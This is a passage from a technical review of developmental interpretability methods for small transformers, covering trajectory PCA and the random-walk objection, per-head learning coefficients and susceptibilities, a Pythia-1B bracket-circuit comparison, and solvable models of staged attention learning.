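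The same derivation also gives a second condition, which the comparison leaves out:

$$(\gamma_k')^2+(\gamma_k-q_k)\,\gamma_k''=0.$$

If a coordinate of the path equals that of the form, the second term is zero, so $\gamma_k'$ must also be zero. At an exact form this holds for every coordinate, so the whole three-dimensional path must stop there. Hoogland and colleagues report that the full path has no such stopping points and that they appear only in individual plots. The two forms therefore meet the definition only approximately, and no stated tolerance separates an approximate form from an ordinary bend.

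### Random walks make similar curves

A random walk is a path in which each position is the previous one plus a random step. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018) proved in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training* that PCA turns long random walks in many dimensions into smooth, regular curves. Random steps in many dimensions are almost at right angles to one another, so the squared distance between two positions is nearly proportional to the number of steps between them. PCA depends only on these distances, so it produces nearly the same curves for all such walks.

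For a walk of $n$ steps, the coordinate on component $k$ is proportional to $\cos(\pi kt/n)$, and the component explains a share of the variance equal to

$$\rho_k=\frac{6}{\pi^2k^2}.$$

Plotting two of these cosines against each other gives a Lissajous curve. For the first two components it is a parabola, because $\cos 2\theta=2\cos^2\theta-1$. The walk reaches the parabola's vertex exactly halfway through, although nothing special happens there.

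The formula also predicts variance shares very close to those of the language model.

| Component | Random walk | Language model | Regression transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| 3 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.05 |

Hoogland and colleagues apply the 61% benchmark to the positional embedding but not to these shares. Given the match, the large share of variance in three components is not evidence that development is simple. The outputs did not necessarily change at random, however, since the model plainly learned a great deal.

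Real training runs can look like random walks too. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein applied PCA to the weights of ResNet-50, an image classifier with about 25 million parameters. In the middle of training, the resulting curves looked almost identical to those of a random walk, except that the first component explained more of the variance. Essential dynamics uses outputs rather than weights, but outputs also change gradually from one checkpoint to the next.

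Researchers have misread such curves before. The blog post *Spaghetti's Shadows are Spirali-Shaped* describes a 2016 paper that applied PCA to network weights over training and found oscillations that were hard to explain. In *The purposeful drunkard*, Vaintrob (2025) recalls making the same mistake with an SGLD sampler. All the large-scale measurements indicated that the sampler was unbiased, but the first two components traced a neat curve, so Vaintrob and a colleague concluded that it was drifting in some hidden direction. The same problem arises in neuroscience, where Dyer and Kording (2023) warn in *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best* that PCA optimises for particular statistical features of the data, which need not match the most intuitive explanation.

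### How well the replies work

Hoogland and colleagues accept that Lissajous curves should be the null hypothesis, and that a turning point alone is not enough evidence of a developmental event. They give several reasons to think that their forms are more than the turning points of a Lissajous curve.

Plotted over time, the components of a simulated random walk form regular waves, but the language model's components resemble such waves only during parts of training. This rules out a random walk with steps of constant size, but not one with shrinking steps, whose components would turn earlier and less regularly. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein found that walks with exponentially shrinking steps resemble their models' paths over all of training.

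Agreement across the three pictures is better evidence, at least for the new-word form. In a plain random walk, the second component turns halfway through and the third turns at one third and two thirds of the way, so they never turn together. In the language model, both are near a turning point at step 7,000. At step 17,700, only the third component is near a turning point while the other two are still moving, as also happens in a random walk. The geometric evidence is therefore weaker for the form at step 17,700, although its content is more convincing.

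Hoogland and colleagues also plot the squared distance from each form to every checkpoint, without smoothing. The curves have flat bottoms near the expected steps, so the smoothing did not create the flat stretches. However, the positions of the forms come from the smoothed path, and the procedure picks centres from which the distance hardly changes.

A flat stretch is also easy to obtain in three dimensions. At almost every point of a smooth space curve, some sphere has contact of order four with the curve, so the first three derivatives of the squared distance from the sphere's centre are zero there. The smoothed path of a random walk has such centres too. The 2024 study's formal definition of a form requires only this kind of contact, which nearly every training step would satisfy. The selection therefore depends on finding the same point in all three pictures.

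A direct test would simulate random walks with the same step sizes as the model's outputs and count how often the same search finds a form in them. In the comments on Vaintrob's essay, one reader suggests a permutation test, which compares the components with those of shuffled data. Shuffling the order of the checkpoints would not answer the objection, because it destroys the gradual movement that random walks also have. Randomly reversing the changes between neighbouring checkpoints would keep the step sizes and remove any consistent direction.

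Widely spaced checkpoints can also make a smooth turn look sharp. Olsson and colleagues used few checkpoints, and the first two components of their path appeared to turn at a sharp point. Hoogland and colleagues used more and found a smooth vertex at the corresponding place. The same turn appears in much larger transformers, which suggests that it is not peculiar to one small model. However, this does not answer the random-walk objection, because random walks also turn.

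### Later uses and criticism

In the same discussion below *The purposeful drunkard*, a co-author of the 2024 study defended the use of turning points. The co-author argued that if a process develops in stages, the first component tends to act as a developmental clock, and the second turns near the middle of development, even if that is far from the halfway training step. The turn would then be informative even though PCA would produce one in any case. The co-author had only partly proved this and advised readers to treat it with caution. Even if the argument is right, the middle of development need not be a boundary between stages.

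Hoogland and colleagues leave essential dynamics out of the 2025 version of the study, and cite Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein on the difficulty of studying loss landscapes with dimensionality reduction. Researchers still use trajectory PCA for regression transformers, applying it jointly to many training runs to compare their paths on the same axes.

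## Measurements of single attention heads

An LLC curve for the whole model can show that something changed during a stage, but not where in the network. Wang and colleagues therefore estimated the LLC separately for each of the sixteen attention heads, using the same training run that Hoogland and colleagues had divided into stages. Later researchers looked at how each head responds to particular tokens. In a 2026 study, researchers tested whether such measurements agree with a circuit they had identified by other means.

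### One head and one kind of text

Wang and colleagues split the weights into those of one head, $v$, and all the others, $u$, and hold $u$ fixed at its checkpoint value $u^*$. They also allow the loss to come from any kind of text. With $\ell'$ for the loss on the chosen text and $B$ for a small ball around the head's weights $v^*$, the volume of low-loss weights becomes

$$V(\epsilon)=\mathrm{vol}\{v\in B:\ \ell'(u^*,v)\le \ell'(u^*,v^*)+\epsilon\}.$$

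The refined LLC is the exponent with which this volume shrinks. It is weight-refined if only some of the weights can vary, data-refined if the text differs from the training text, or both if both conditions hold. To estimate it, the SGLD sampler moves only the head's weights and computes the loss on the chosen text. Wang and colleagues used four chains of 200 steps, with a step size of 0.001, an inverse temperature $n\beta$ of 30 and a localisation strength of 200.

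The sixteen values do not add up to the LLC of the attention layers. For the loss $(u+v)^2$, each weight alone has a coefficient of 1/2, but the two together also have a coefficient of 1/2, so the sum is too large. The sum can also be too small. Ji and colleagues give the loss $u^2v^2$, which stays at zero if either weight moves alone from the origin, although the two together have a coefficient of 1/2. Measuring heads one at a time can therefore count a shared role twice or miss it.

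Changing the text also makes it even harder to meet the definition's requirement that the checkpoint be a local minimum of $\ell'$. A model trained on mixed text need not be at a minimum of its loss on one kind of text, such as computer code, even at the end of training.

### How the sixteen curves separate

The heads' weight-refined curves look alike early in training and diverge later. To find out whether the differences mean anything, Wang and colleagues classified the heads by what they do at the end of training.

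| Group | Heads | Behaviour at the end of training |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 0:1, 0:4 | Attend to the token before the current one |
| Current-token | 0:5 | Attends almost only to the current token; its purpose is unclear |
| Induction | 1:6, 1:7 | Copy what followed an earlier occurrence |
| Multigram, mainly brackets and pairs | 0:7, 1:3, 1:5 | Help to close brackets and quotation marks, or complete pairs such as "neither … nor" |
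| Other multigram | 0:0, 0:2, 0:3, 0:6, 1:0, 1:1, 1:2, 1:4 | Predict n-grams and skip n-grams |

The classification relies on mean ablation, which replaces a head's output with its average over many texts. For each head, Wang and colleagues collected the 1,000 predictions that worsened most and checked each for induction patterns, then for brackets and similar pairs, then against a list of skip n-grams. They counted a remaining prediction as an n-gram if the sequence from the most attended token to the predicted one occurred at least twice in the collection. Because this criterion is loose, "multigram head" is partly a label for heads that fit nothing more specific. Some heads' labels are much firmer than others, since brackets and similar pairs explain 98% of the affected predictions for head 1:5, but only 43% for 1:3 and 23% for 0:7.

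Wang and colleagues then grouped the curves with K-means, an algorithm that puts each curve in the group whose average it is closest to. They gave it no information about the heads' behaviour, but its groups largely matched the types. The result was clearest in layer 1, where four clustering algorithms all separated the two induction heads from the other six. When allowed more groups, the algorithms also paired 1:3 with 1:5, the two heads that close brackets or complete pairs.

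The clustering is less clear in layer 0. With two groups, the multigram head 0:0 is grouped with the previous-token and current-token heads. This may reflect how 0:0 develops, since it attends to spaces for part of training and only later becomes an ordinary multigram head. But the researchers chose the number of groups by eye, and the standard statistics for judging a clustering were of little use with eight curves per layer.

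At the end of training, layer 1 heads that store many different multigrams have higher refined LLCs than those that follow a short rule, such as copying or closing brackets. This would be expected if the refined LLC measures how much information a head's weights must hold.

### Curves measured on code

Code constantly repeats variable names and syntax, and contains few of the phrases common in ordinary prose. Wang and colleagues therefore correctly predicted that induction heads would have higher refined LLCs on GitHub code than on the training text, and that multigram heads would have lower ones.

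The measurement also distinguished the two induction heads, 1:6 and 1:7. They finished with almost the same value on the training text, but 1:6 finished much higher on code. If the difference is meaningful, 1:6 should specialise in the kinds of repetition found in code. The predictions that worsened most when 1:6 was ablated did involve more punctuation and special characters than those that worsened most when 1:7 was ablated.

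The code curves also show when each head forms. The curve for head 1:7 bends and peaks several thousand steps before the curve for head 1:6, which matches their order within LM4 in the ablation results. When the sampler varies the weights of both heads together, the curve turns when the model's ICL score stops dropping.

### What happens to the multigrams after LM2

By the end of LM2, the model predicts many n-grams and skip n-grams. To see what happens to this ability afterward, Wang and colleagues replaced the training text with the predictions of a one-layer model. The loss is then the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the two-layer model's probabilities are from the one-layer model's. A one-layer model can predict bigrams and simple skip n-grams but can't form an induction circuit, so this version of the refined LLC measures how much a head's weights matter for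 the simple patterns.

The curves resemble the ordinary-text curves until about LM3, then fall relative to them. The relative fall is largest for the previous-token, current-token and induction heads, which develop other functions, and for the multigram heads in layer 0. The fall for the multigram heads was surprising, because ablation indicated that they mainly predict multigrams throughout training.

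The affected predictions at steps 8,500 and 50,000 suggest, as an explanation, that the heads change function during training. At the earlier step, head 0:7 helps to complete words such as "transient", "transactions" and "Fitzgerald". By the end, it supports bracket matching, and none of those words remains among its most affected predictions. Head 0:0 first predicts "ago" in phrases such as "years ago". By the end, head 1:0 in the second layer has taken over those phrases, and 0:0 predicts "ago" only as the end of words such as "Santiago" and "archipelago". Even 0:1 and 0:4, which later become previous-token heads, start out predicting n-grams.

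Wang and colleagues infer that the multigram heads in both layers memorise simple patterns independently until around the end of LM3, when the first-layer heads begin to take on their supporting role. The composition scores between the two sets of heads support this inference, since they fall during LM2 and rise together from LM4.

A more direct test used path patching, which alters what one head receives from another without changing the rest of the network. The researchers ablated the first-layer multigram heads only as inputs to 1:5, the head that closes brackets. The loss on nested brackets began to rise at about the point in training where the other evidence placed the change of roles. On non-nested brackets, 1:5 depended little on the first-layer heads by the end of training.

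In all four training runs that Wang and colleagues examined, the refined LLCs of the multigram heads began to fall after LM2. This adds to the usual description of LM3 as the stage of previous-token heads. Forgotten multigrams are a possible source of the dip in the whole model's LLC, and they would involve eleven heads rather than the two previous-token heads. The timing fits, but nobody has shown that the forgetting causes the dip.

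### Other runs and cheaper measurements

The dip in the whole-model LLC is less reliable than the change in the heads. Wang and colleagues report that some of their four runs have no LM3, meaning no stage in which the whole-model LLC falls, whereas Hoogland and colleagues found LM3 in all five of theirs. The two studies used different estimator settings. When Wang and colleagues measured the whole-model LLC on other kinds of text with the newer settings, the dip flattened out for children's stories, foreign languages and code, and moved to between steps 5,500 and 8,000 for the other datasets. They attribute these shifts to the higher inverse temperature rather than to the texts. If they are right, a modest change in one setting can move a stage boundary by 1,000 steps.

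The head groups carried over reasonably well to the three additional runs. Every run had one current-token head. Two of the four runs had two previous-token heads and two induction heads, while the other two had one of each. The positions of these heads varied between runs, and in one run the induction head was 1:0. Clusters fitted to the first run's curves classified most heads in the other runs correctly, although in one run they placed a previous-token head in the current-token group.

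Wang and colleagues also repeated the analysis with the trace of the Hessian, the sum of the loss's curvatures. For the whole model, the trace appears to show the LM1–LM2 and LM3–LM4 boundaries but not the LM2–LM3 boundary, and it continues to rise during LM5. For single heads, it is noisier and groups them less clearly. Head 1:6, for example, could be mistaken for a multigram head. The trace's partial agreement with the local learning coefficient is useful because the trace is calculated from second derivatives at one point, without sampling weights, so the two methods are unlikely to have the same errors.

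At the end of training, the refined LLC ranks the heads in nearly the same order as resampling ablation, which replaces a head's output with its output on a different text. The Hessian trace gives a similar order. Ablation is therefore enough to find which heads matter most in a finished model, and it generally takes less computation. The refined LLC adds information mostly through the shape of its curves over training.

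### Susceptibilities

One can also choose a single prediction, rather than a whole dataset such as code, and ask how a head's measurement responds when that prediction becomes slightly more common in the data. This response is called the susceptibility, a term from physics, where it describes, for example, how strongly a magnetic field magnetises a material.

Let $L$ be the average loss and $\ell_{xy}$ the loss on one token $y$ after the context $x$. Giving this prediction a small extra weight $h$ changes the loss that the sampler uses to $L+h(\ell_{xy}-L)$. If only the head's weights vary, the probability density of a draw changes by a factor proportional to $e^{-n\beta h(\ell_{xy}-L)}$. Let $\phi$ be the rise in the average loss for a given draw. Differentiating its mean with respect to $h$ and dividing by $n\beta$ gives the susceptibility of the head for that token:

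$$\chi_{xy}=-\mathrm{Cov}\left(\phi,\ \ell_{xy}-L\right).$$

The researchers can therefore compute the susceptibility from draws on the original data. Suppose that one draw raises the average loss by 0.2 nats and the token's loss by 1.2, and that another, equally likely, raises both by 0.1. The token's loss rises by 1.0 more than the average in the first draw and by no more than the average in the second, so damage to the head that hurts overall hurts this token especially. The covariance between the rise in average loss and the token's excess rise is 0.025, which makes the susceptibility −0.025. A negative value suggests that the head helps to predict the token, and a positive value suggests that it makes the prediction worse.

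The susceptibility is approximately proportional to the rate at which the head's refined LLC changes as the token becomes more common. It is a finer-grained version of the comparison between prose and code.

### A map of the tokens

*Embryology of a Language Model* computes susceptibilities in the same two-layer network for 260,000 tokens in context, drawn equally from thirteen datasets. Each token has sixteen susceptibilities, one per head. The paper uses UMAP, which places points with similar values close together, to draw low-dimensional maps of the tokens at steps 900, 9,000, 17,500 and 49,900. It colours the tokens by eight categories, including word beginnings, word endings, numbers, spaces and induction patterns.

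The first principal component explains 98.8% of the variation at step 900 and 95.2% at the end of training. It reflects whether the sixteen heads together tend to favour or suppress a token. The small remainder contains all the differences between individual heads' responses.

The categories are hardly separated at step 900. Their average susceptibilities change rapidly between steps 900 and 9,000, across LM2 and LM3, but the categories still look mixed on the map at step 9,000. By step 17,500, induction patterns lie on one side of the map and word endings on the other. The second component accounts for this separation. Its share of the variation among induction tokens rises from 2.3% to 6.4% between steps 9,000 and 17,500, a period that includes almost all of LM4. *Structural Inference* found earlier, in a separate analysis of each layer, that the second component gives large weights to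 heads 0:1, 0:4 and 0:5 in layer 0 and to heads 1:6 and 1:7 in layer 1.

The susceptibilities for induction patterns start to change at about step 2,000, well before LM4. The composition scores between the heads of the induction circuit also begin to rise around then. By both measurements, the circuit begins to form in LM2, and the sharp change comes in LM4.

The map also contained a structure that nobody had been looking for and that none of the scores used by Hoogland and colleagues could have detected. Around step 1,000, the susceptibilities for spaces and other spacing tokens begin to fall. By step 9,000, some of these tokens have split off from the rest of the map, and they later rejoin it as a projection that the paper calls the spacing fin. The fin consists of spacing tokens that follow other spacing tokens, and those further out follow more of them on average. The researchers suggest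 that the model has learned to count spaces, possibly with many heads at once, but they don't explain how it would do so.

UMAP can create clusters that do not exist in the data. The researchers therefore varied its number-of-neighbours setting from 15 to the equivalent of 8,000 and ignored any structure that did not appear throughout. The fin appeared at every setting, although it is not visible in a plot of the first three principal components. Its prominence probably also depends on the tokenizer, which often leaves spaces as separate tokens.

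Three further training runs produced maps with the same overall shape, a similar arrangement of the categories and a spacing fin, although the heads responsible differed between runs. The fin also developed differently, with the spacing tokens splitting off in the first two runs but not in the third and fourth. The researchers examined the further runs less closely and used the same four steps for all of them, although the stage boundaries differ slightly. The final arrangement is therefore better established than how it developed.

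These maps come from the same kind of SGLD sampling as the refined LLC, so an error in the sampler could affect both. Wang and Murfet's check avoids this weakness because they changed the training data and trained new models. The induction circuit formed sooner when they gave more weight to the tokens most strongly associated with the second component, and later or not at all when they gave those tokens less weight. They also stunted the spacing fin and produced a similar one for delimiters such as brackets. The induction result is less surprising, since Aoyama and colleagues had found that induction heads need enough repetition in the training text. The fin experiments are stronger evidence, because the only earlier sign of such a structure came from the susceptibilities.

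### A comparison with a known circuit in Pythia-1B

The two-layer model is small enough for researchers to inspect every head. In November 2026, Ji and colleagues used a larger model, Pythia-1B, to test whether geometric measurements find the same components as interventions do. Pythia-1B has 154 public checkpoints. Each of its sixteen layers has eight attention heads and one feed-forward block, which makes 144 components in total.

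Other researchers had already applied the LLC and related methods to Pythia models. Ji and colleagues cite *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals and colleagues, 2026), which covers models of up to 6.9 billion parameters. They say that earlier estimates at this scale were of whole models, or of components whose roles nobody had established independently.

The task was to close nested brackets of four types. Ji and colleagues chose it because the correct algorithm is known: keep a stack of the open brackets and close the most recent one. Pythia-1B ranks the correct closing bracket first at only 59.5% of the relevant positions, but most of its errors are opening brackets, which are usually also allowed there. Among only the four closing brackets, it ranks the correct one first 86% of the time.

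To identify the circuit without using any geometry, the researchers switched off each component in turn, then restored components one by one until most of the model's preference for the correct bracket returned. They used further tests to assign roles to 26 components, which encode the tokens, update the stack, read off the required type, convert it into a closing bracket and shape the final prediction. Removing the directions that represent the stack lowered accuracy on new strings from 61.4% to 14.8%, while removing random directions left it at about 60%.

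They also changed how the geometry is measured, using the KL divergence from the checkpoint's own predictions as the loss. This loss is zero at the checkpoint and never negative, so every checkpoint is an exact minimum, which removes the most serious objection to LLC estimates in mid-training. The drawback is that the loss describes how firmly the weights fix the model's current predictions, whether those are right or wrong. They also accepted a draw only if it barely changed the predictions, with a KL divergence of at most 0.02 nats.

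Within this region, the estimate depends almost entirely on curvature, as described by the Fisher information matrix, which contains the second derivatives of the KL loss. At low inverse temperatures the estimate is proportional to the trace of this matrix, and at high ones it becomes the soft count of steep directions. The count never levelled off. Between the two highest settings in the main comparison, a tenfold increase in the inverse temperature made it about four times as large. There is no clear gap between steep and flat directions, so the count depends on the cutoff chosen between them.

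For each component, Ji and colleagues compared changes in these quantities between neighbouring checkpoints with changes in its causal effect, measured as the KL divergence from switching it off. They used partial rank correlations, which compare rankings after removing what can be predicted from the model's loss, the size of its weights and the training step. The table gives the medians. The last column pairs each component's geometry with the typical causal effect in the model at each checkpoint instead of the component's own effect.

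| Geometric quantity | All 144 | 26 circuit components | 118 others | Typical causal effect instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher trace | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Count of steep directions | 0.40 | 0.09 | 0.47 | 0.13 |
| Gain Fisher | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.12 |

A component's Fisher trace correlates with its own causal effect at 0.51. The correlation is positive for 97% of the components, and the result is nearly the same on new bracket strings. But the Fisher trace correlates about as well with the typical causal effect (0.50), so most of the agreement comes from a trend that the whole model shares. Some of the signal is specific to each component, since pairing a component with a random other one gives a correlation of only 0.26.

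The count of steep directions is more specific, but it does worst on the 26 components that form the circuit. Ji and colleagues explain that these components gain influence mainly along directions that were already steep, which raises the sum of the curvatures but not the count. The gain Fisher measures how much the predictions change when a component's output becomes slightly stronger or weaker. Its near-perfect score is unsurprising because the measurement is close to a mild version of switching the component off.

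At the final checkpoint, the estimate and the causal effect rank the components similarly on the synthetic strings, with a correlation of 0.64, but the correlation is only 0.16 on brackets in natural text. Both correlations also depend on how the weights are scaled. They rose to 0.86 and 0.56 when every weight received the same absolute disturbance instead of one proportional to the size of its weight matrix. No theory of the LLC determines which scaling to use, because the true coefficient is the same under each.

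Ji and colleagues combined weights from different checkpoints to find what caused changes in the Fisher trace of 33 selected components. The component's own weights accounted for only 21% of the change. Earlier parts of the network, which determine the component's input, accounted for 35%, and the rest of the model, mainly later layers, accounted for 44%. The curve for head 0:1 in the small model could likewise rise because heads 1:6 and 1:7 have started to use its output, even if 0:1 itself has not changed.

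Measuring attention heads one at a time can miss their joint effect, as it did for the eight heads in Pythia's first layer. At step 32,000, switching off all eight together lowered the score for the correct bracket by 2.80, while the effects of switching off each one alone added up to 0.08. Over training, the sum of the heads' Fisher traces followed the sum of their separate effects, but not their joint effect.

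### How far the sampler moves the weights

Ji and colleagues imposed their limit on the draws because SGLD chains do not stay near the checkpoint by themselves. When they ran the sampler in the usual way in their first survey of Pythia-1B, a typical chain moved each weight by 4.8 times the weights' typical size. With the reference software's standard settings, the figure was 3.0 or 6.9 times, depending on the step size, and none of the chains ended at weights that left the model's predictions intact.

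The noise caused nearly all of this movement. In the first survey, the noise in a typical update was about 100,000 times as large as the loss gradient. For the complete model, the loss on closing brackets rose from 1.4 to 10.6 nats, close to the 10.8 nats of a model that assigns equal probability to all tokens. Strengthening the localisation did not solve the problem, because when it was strong enough to keep the chains near the checkpoint, the loss gradient became negligible and the sampler drew from a plain Gaussian distribution.

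An estimate from such draws mostly reflects the undisturbed loss. If the disturbed model always ends up with the same loss, the estimate equals $n\beta$ times the difference between a constant and the current loss, so its curve is the loss curve upside down. For the whole Pythia-1B model, the estimates correlated at 0.99 with the negative of the loss over training.

### Consequences for the small model's curves

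The displacement is less extreme in the two-layer model, but still large. Wang and colleagues' settings move a weight by about 0.07 in a direction that does not affect the loss, and Hoogland and colleagues' settings move it by about 0.1. Neither study reports the typical size of the weights. As a rough guide, a matrix that keeps signals at the same strength in a network of width 256 has weights of about $1/\sqrt{256}$, or 0.06. By this estimate, the sampler would move the weights by one or two times their own size.

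The published figures can also be used to test whether the small model's LLC curve is just its loss curve upside down. Dividing each change in the LLC by 21.7 and subtracting the result from the fall in the test loss gives the fall in the disturbed model's average loss.

| Stage | Fall in test loss (nats) | Fall in disturbed model's loss (nats) | LLC change if the disturbed loss had stayed constant | Measured LLC change |
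|---|---|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 2.33 | 1.11 | +50.6 | +26.4 |
| LM2 | 1.22 | 0.18 | +26.5 | +22.5 |
| LM3 | 0.18 | 0.25 | +3.9 | −1.57 |
| LM4 | 0.40 | 0.00 | +8.7 | +8.62 |
| LM5 | 0.34 | 0.26 | +7.4 | +1.77 |

In LM4, the LLC rises almost exactly as much as the falling loss alone would make it rise. The disturbance removes all of the model's improvement in that stage, as one might expect of a circuit that needs two heads to fit together precisely. LM2 nearly follows the same pattern. In LM3 and LM5, the model improves in ways that survive the disturbance, which the loss curve alone would not have shown. The criticism therefore weakens the rises in LM2 and LM4 as independent evidence of a change in geometry, but it does not explain the dip in LM3 or the flat stretch in LM5.

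Curvature estimates also suggest that the sampler reaches well beyond the region where the loss is quadratic. Wang and colleagues estimated curvatures of up to about 5,000 at some point in training, though from only three samples of text. If the loss were quadratic, chains with the settings of Hoogland and colleagues would become unstable at a curvature of about 180. The chains were stable, so unless the small sample inflated the estimates, the loss must level off within the distance the chains cover.

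The disturbance is smaller for single heads because the rest of the network stays intact. An estimate of 15 for one head means that the loss rises by half a nat on average. Ji and colleagues allowed the loss to change by at most 0.1 nats, which corresponds to an estimate of 3. Above that value, a refined LLC is better understood as a kind of ablation that randomly changes the head's weights instead of removing its output. Wang and colleagues make the same comparison, and it would explain why ablation ranks the heads so similarly. It does not make the groups of heads an illusion, since different methods found them and the path-patching experiment did not use the sampler.

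Ji and colleagues' procedure would be much easier to apply to the small model, which has only sixteen heads of about 33,000 parameters each, compared with 2.1 million per head in Pythia-1B. Repeating the head curves with the KL loss and with draws that preserve the predictions would show whether the groups, and the fall in the multigram heads' curves after LM2, also exist close to the checkpoint.

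## Stages predicted by solvable models of attention

A solvable model of attention is simple enough that theorists can derive mathematically how its training proceeds or where it may stall. Unlike a measured curve, these derivations can explain why training pauses and what has to change before it continues. To make them possible, researchers replace text with artificial sequences and use only one or two attention layers. They usually merge the query and key matrices into one, and most compute the gradient over all possible data, which removes the noise of ordinary training.

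### Why multiplied weights produce a plateau

The weights in an attention model multiply one another. For example, what a head adds to the stream depends on its value matrix times its output matrix. The smallest system of this kind has two weights, $a$ and $b$, whose product should equal 1:

$$\ell=\tfrac12(1-ab)^2.$$

Under gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, the weights change at the rates

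$$\frac{da}{dt}=b\,(1-ab),\qquad \frac{db}{dt}=a\,(1-ab).$$

The speed of each weight is proportional to the other weight, so when both are close to zero, both hardly move. If they start equal they stay equal, and their product $x=ab$ obeys

$$\frac{dx}{dt}=2x(1-x).$$

The product grows exponentially while it is small and levels off near 1, so the loss stays near 0.5 for a while and then falls almost to zero. The product reaches one half at time $\tfrac12\ln\frac{1-x_0}{x_0}$, where $x_0$ is its starting value. This time is 4.6 when $x_0$ is 0.0001 and 9.2 when $x_0$ is 0.00000001. The smaller start delays the drop in loss but doesn't slow it, because the product always takes 2.2 units of time to rise from 0.1 to 0.9.

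The wait depends strongly on how many weights have to grow together. In the following table, every weight starts at 0.01.

| Weights multiplied | Loss | Time until the product reaches one half |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $\tfrac12(1-a)^2$ | 0.7 |
| 2 | $\tfrac12(1-ab)^2$ | 4.6 |
| 3 | $\tfrac12(1-abc)^2$ | 99 |

The point $a=b=0$ is a saddle point. The gradient there is zero, but the loss falls if both weights move in the same direction and rises if they move in opposite directions. A second product with a smaller target adds a second saddle:

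$$\ell=\tfrac12(1-ab)^2+\tfrac12\left(\tfrac12-cd\right)^2.$$

If both products start at 0.00000001, $ab$ reaches half its target at time 9.2 and $cd$ reaches half its target at time 17.7. In between, the weights stay near $a=b=1$, $c=d=0$, where the gradient is again zero. This is called saddle-to-saddle dynamics, because training stays near one saddle after another and the loss drops quickly in between. The strength of each pattern in the data determines the order in which the model learns them, and the size of the initial weights determines how long the plateaus last.

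Softmax attention differs from this example because its weights always sum to one, so an untrained head passes on an average over every position it can attend to instead of passing on nothing.

### Single-token counts before bigrams

The best-known stages in a small attention model come from the task in *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, where a different Markov chain generates each sequence. Edelman and colleagues identified the stages by measuring how far a two-layer transformer's predictions were from those of several fixed strategies. The model first gave all tokens equal probability. It soon began to predict each token according to its frequency in the current input (in-context unigrams). After a long plateau, it switched abruptly to in-context bigrams. A one-layer transformer never made this switch. When the task required in-context 3-grams, a model with three heads per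 layer went through four stages, whereas models with a single head did no better than bigrams.

To explain the plateau, Edelman and colleagues reduced the transformer to a minimal model without softmax. The score it gives to token $s$ after position $p$ is

$$f(s)=\sum_{i\le p}\mathbb 1[x_i=s]\,\sum_{j} v_j\,W(x_p,\,x_{i-j+1}).$$

The vector $v$ represents the first layer and determines how far back the model attends from each position. The matrix $W$ represents the second layer and compares the tokens found there with the current token. If only $v_2$ is nonzero and $W$ is the identity matrix, the model counts how often $s$ has followed the current token, which gives in-context bigrams. If only $v_1$ is nonzero and all entries of $W$ are equal, it counts every occurrence of $s$, which gives in-context unigrams.

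The two layers multiply each other, as $a$ and $b$ do above, but they learn at different speeds. For chains with two states, the researchers calculated the first two gradient steps from a uniform start. After one step, $W$ is already larger on its diagonal, so the second layer has begun to match identical tokens. The first layer gets a misleading signal, which mostly strengthens $v_1$, and $v_2$ becomes the largest entry only in the second step. If the second layer learns slowly, the model therefore has a nearly uniform $W$ and a large $v_1$ for some time, which is the unigram solution.

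The explanation is plausible but incomplete. In experiments, the minimal model spent little or no time at the unigram solution, so it hardly shows the plateau it was built to explain. The proof that two steps are enough to reach the bigram solution also relies on switching to especially informative chains for the second step. The evidence that the second layer learns first is less clear in the full transformer.

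The calculation also predicts that the first layer will temporarily learn to look back by any odd number of tokens, although only looking back by one is useful. A two-state chain shows roughly why. Tokens $j$ steps apart have correlation $\lambda^j$, where $\lambda$ is between −1 and 1 and differs from chain to chain. The benefit of looking back $j$ tokens is roughly the average of $\lambda^{j+1}$ over all chains. This average is 1/6 for $j=1$ and 1/15 for $j=3$, but zero for $j=2$ because $\lambda$ is negative as often as it is positive. The real transformer showed the same alternating pattern shortly before its second drop in loss.

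They also tested whether the unigram stage helps the model reach the bigram solution. Transformers trained on chains where single-token frequencies carry no information learned bigrams much faster, even when tested on the original chains. An early stage can therefore delay the next one instead of helping the model reach it.

### Shorter n-grams as stopping points

The two-step calculation covers only bigrams and two states. *Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers* (Varre, Yüce and Flammarion, 2025) covers any $n$ and any vocabulary size, but it studies where in the loss landscape the gradient is close to zero rather than the path training takes through it.

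Their starting point is a formula for the gradient of the cross-entropy loss. If $p_\theta(x)$ is the model's prediction after a sequence $x$ and $p(\cdot\mid x)$ is the true distribution of the next token, then

$$\nabla L=\mathbb E\,\big\langle\, p_\theta(x)-p(\cdot\mid x),\ \nabla\ln p_\theta(x)\,\big\rangle .$$

The first factor is the prediction error, and the second describes how the prediction responds to a small change in the weights. Suppose a model uses only the previous token, and small changes to its weights affect its predictions only in ways that depend on this token. If the model is right on average after each previous token, its errors cancel and the gradient is zero. The model could predict better by using an older token, but no small change to its weights would make its predictions depend on that token.

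Varre and colleagues then construct a two-layer transformer in this situation. Each first-layer head retrieves the token at one particular distance, and the second layer looks for earlier places in the input where the retrieved tokens match. They turn an n-gram model into a $k$-gram model with smaller $k$ by setting to zero both the value matrices of the unneeded heads and the second-layer weights that act on those heads' outputs. Because both factors are zero, changing either one alone has no effect, as with $c$ and $d$ in the example above.

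Their theorem bounds the gradient at this point, $\theta_k$:

$$\lVert\nabla L(\theta_k)\rVert=\sqrt c\;O\!\left(\mathbb E\,\lVert p(\cdot\mid\text{last }k-1\text{ tokens})-\hat p_k\rVert^2\right)+O\!\left(T\sqrt c\,e^{-c}\right).$$

Here $T$ is the sequence length, $c$ is the scale of the attention weights, and $\hat p_k$ is the model's estimate from counting matches in its input. The first term is the error from counting in a finite sequence. The second term arises because softmax with finite weights always leaves some attention on the wrong positions. Both terms vanish when $T$ and $c$ go to infinity together, so Varre and colleagues call the $k$-gram solutions near-stationary.

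They state that the counting error falls exponentially with $T$, but the mean squared error of an estimated frequency ordinarily falls only as $1/T$. If $c$ grows in proportion to $T$, the bound would go to zero only as $1/\sqrt T$, which is slow enough to matter for short inputs.

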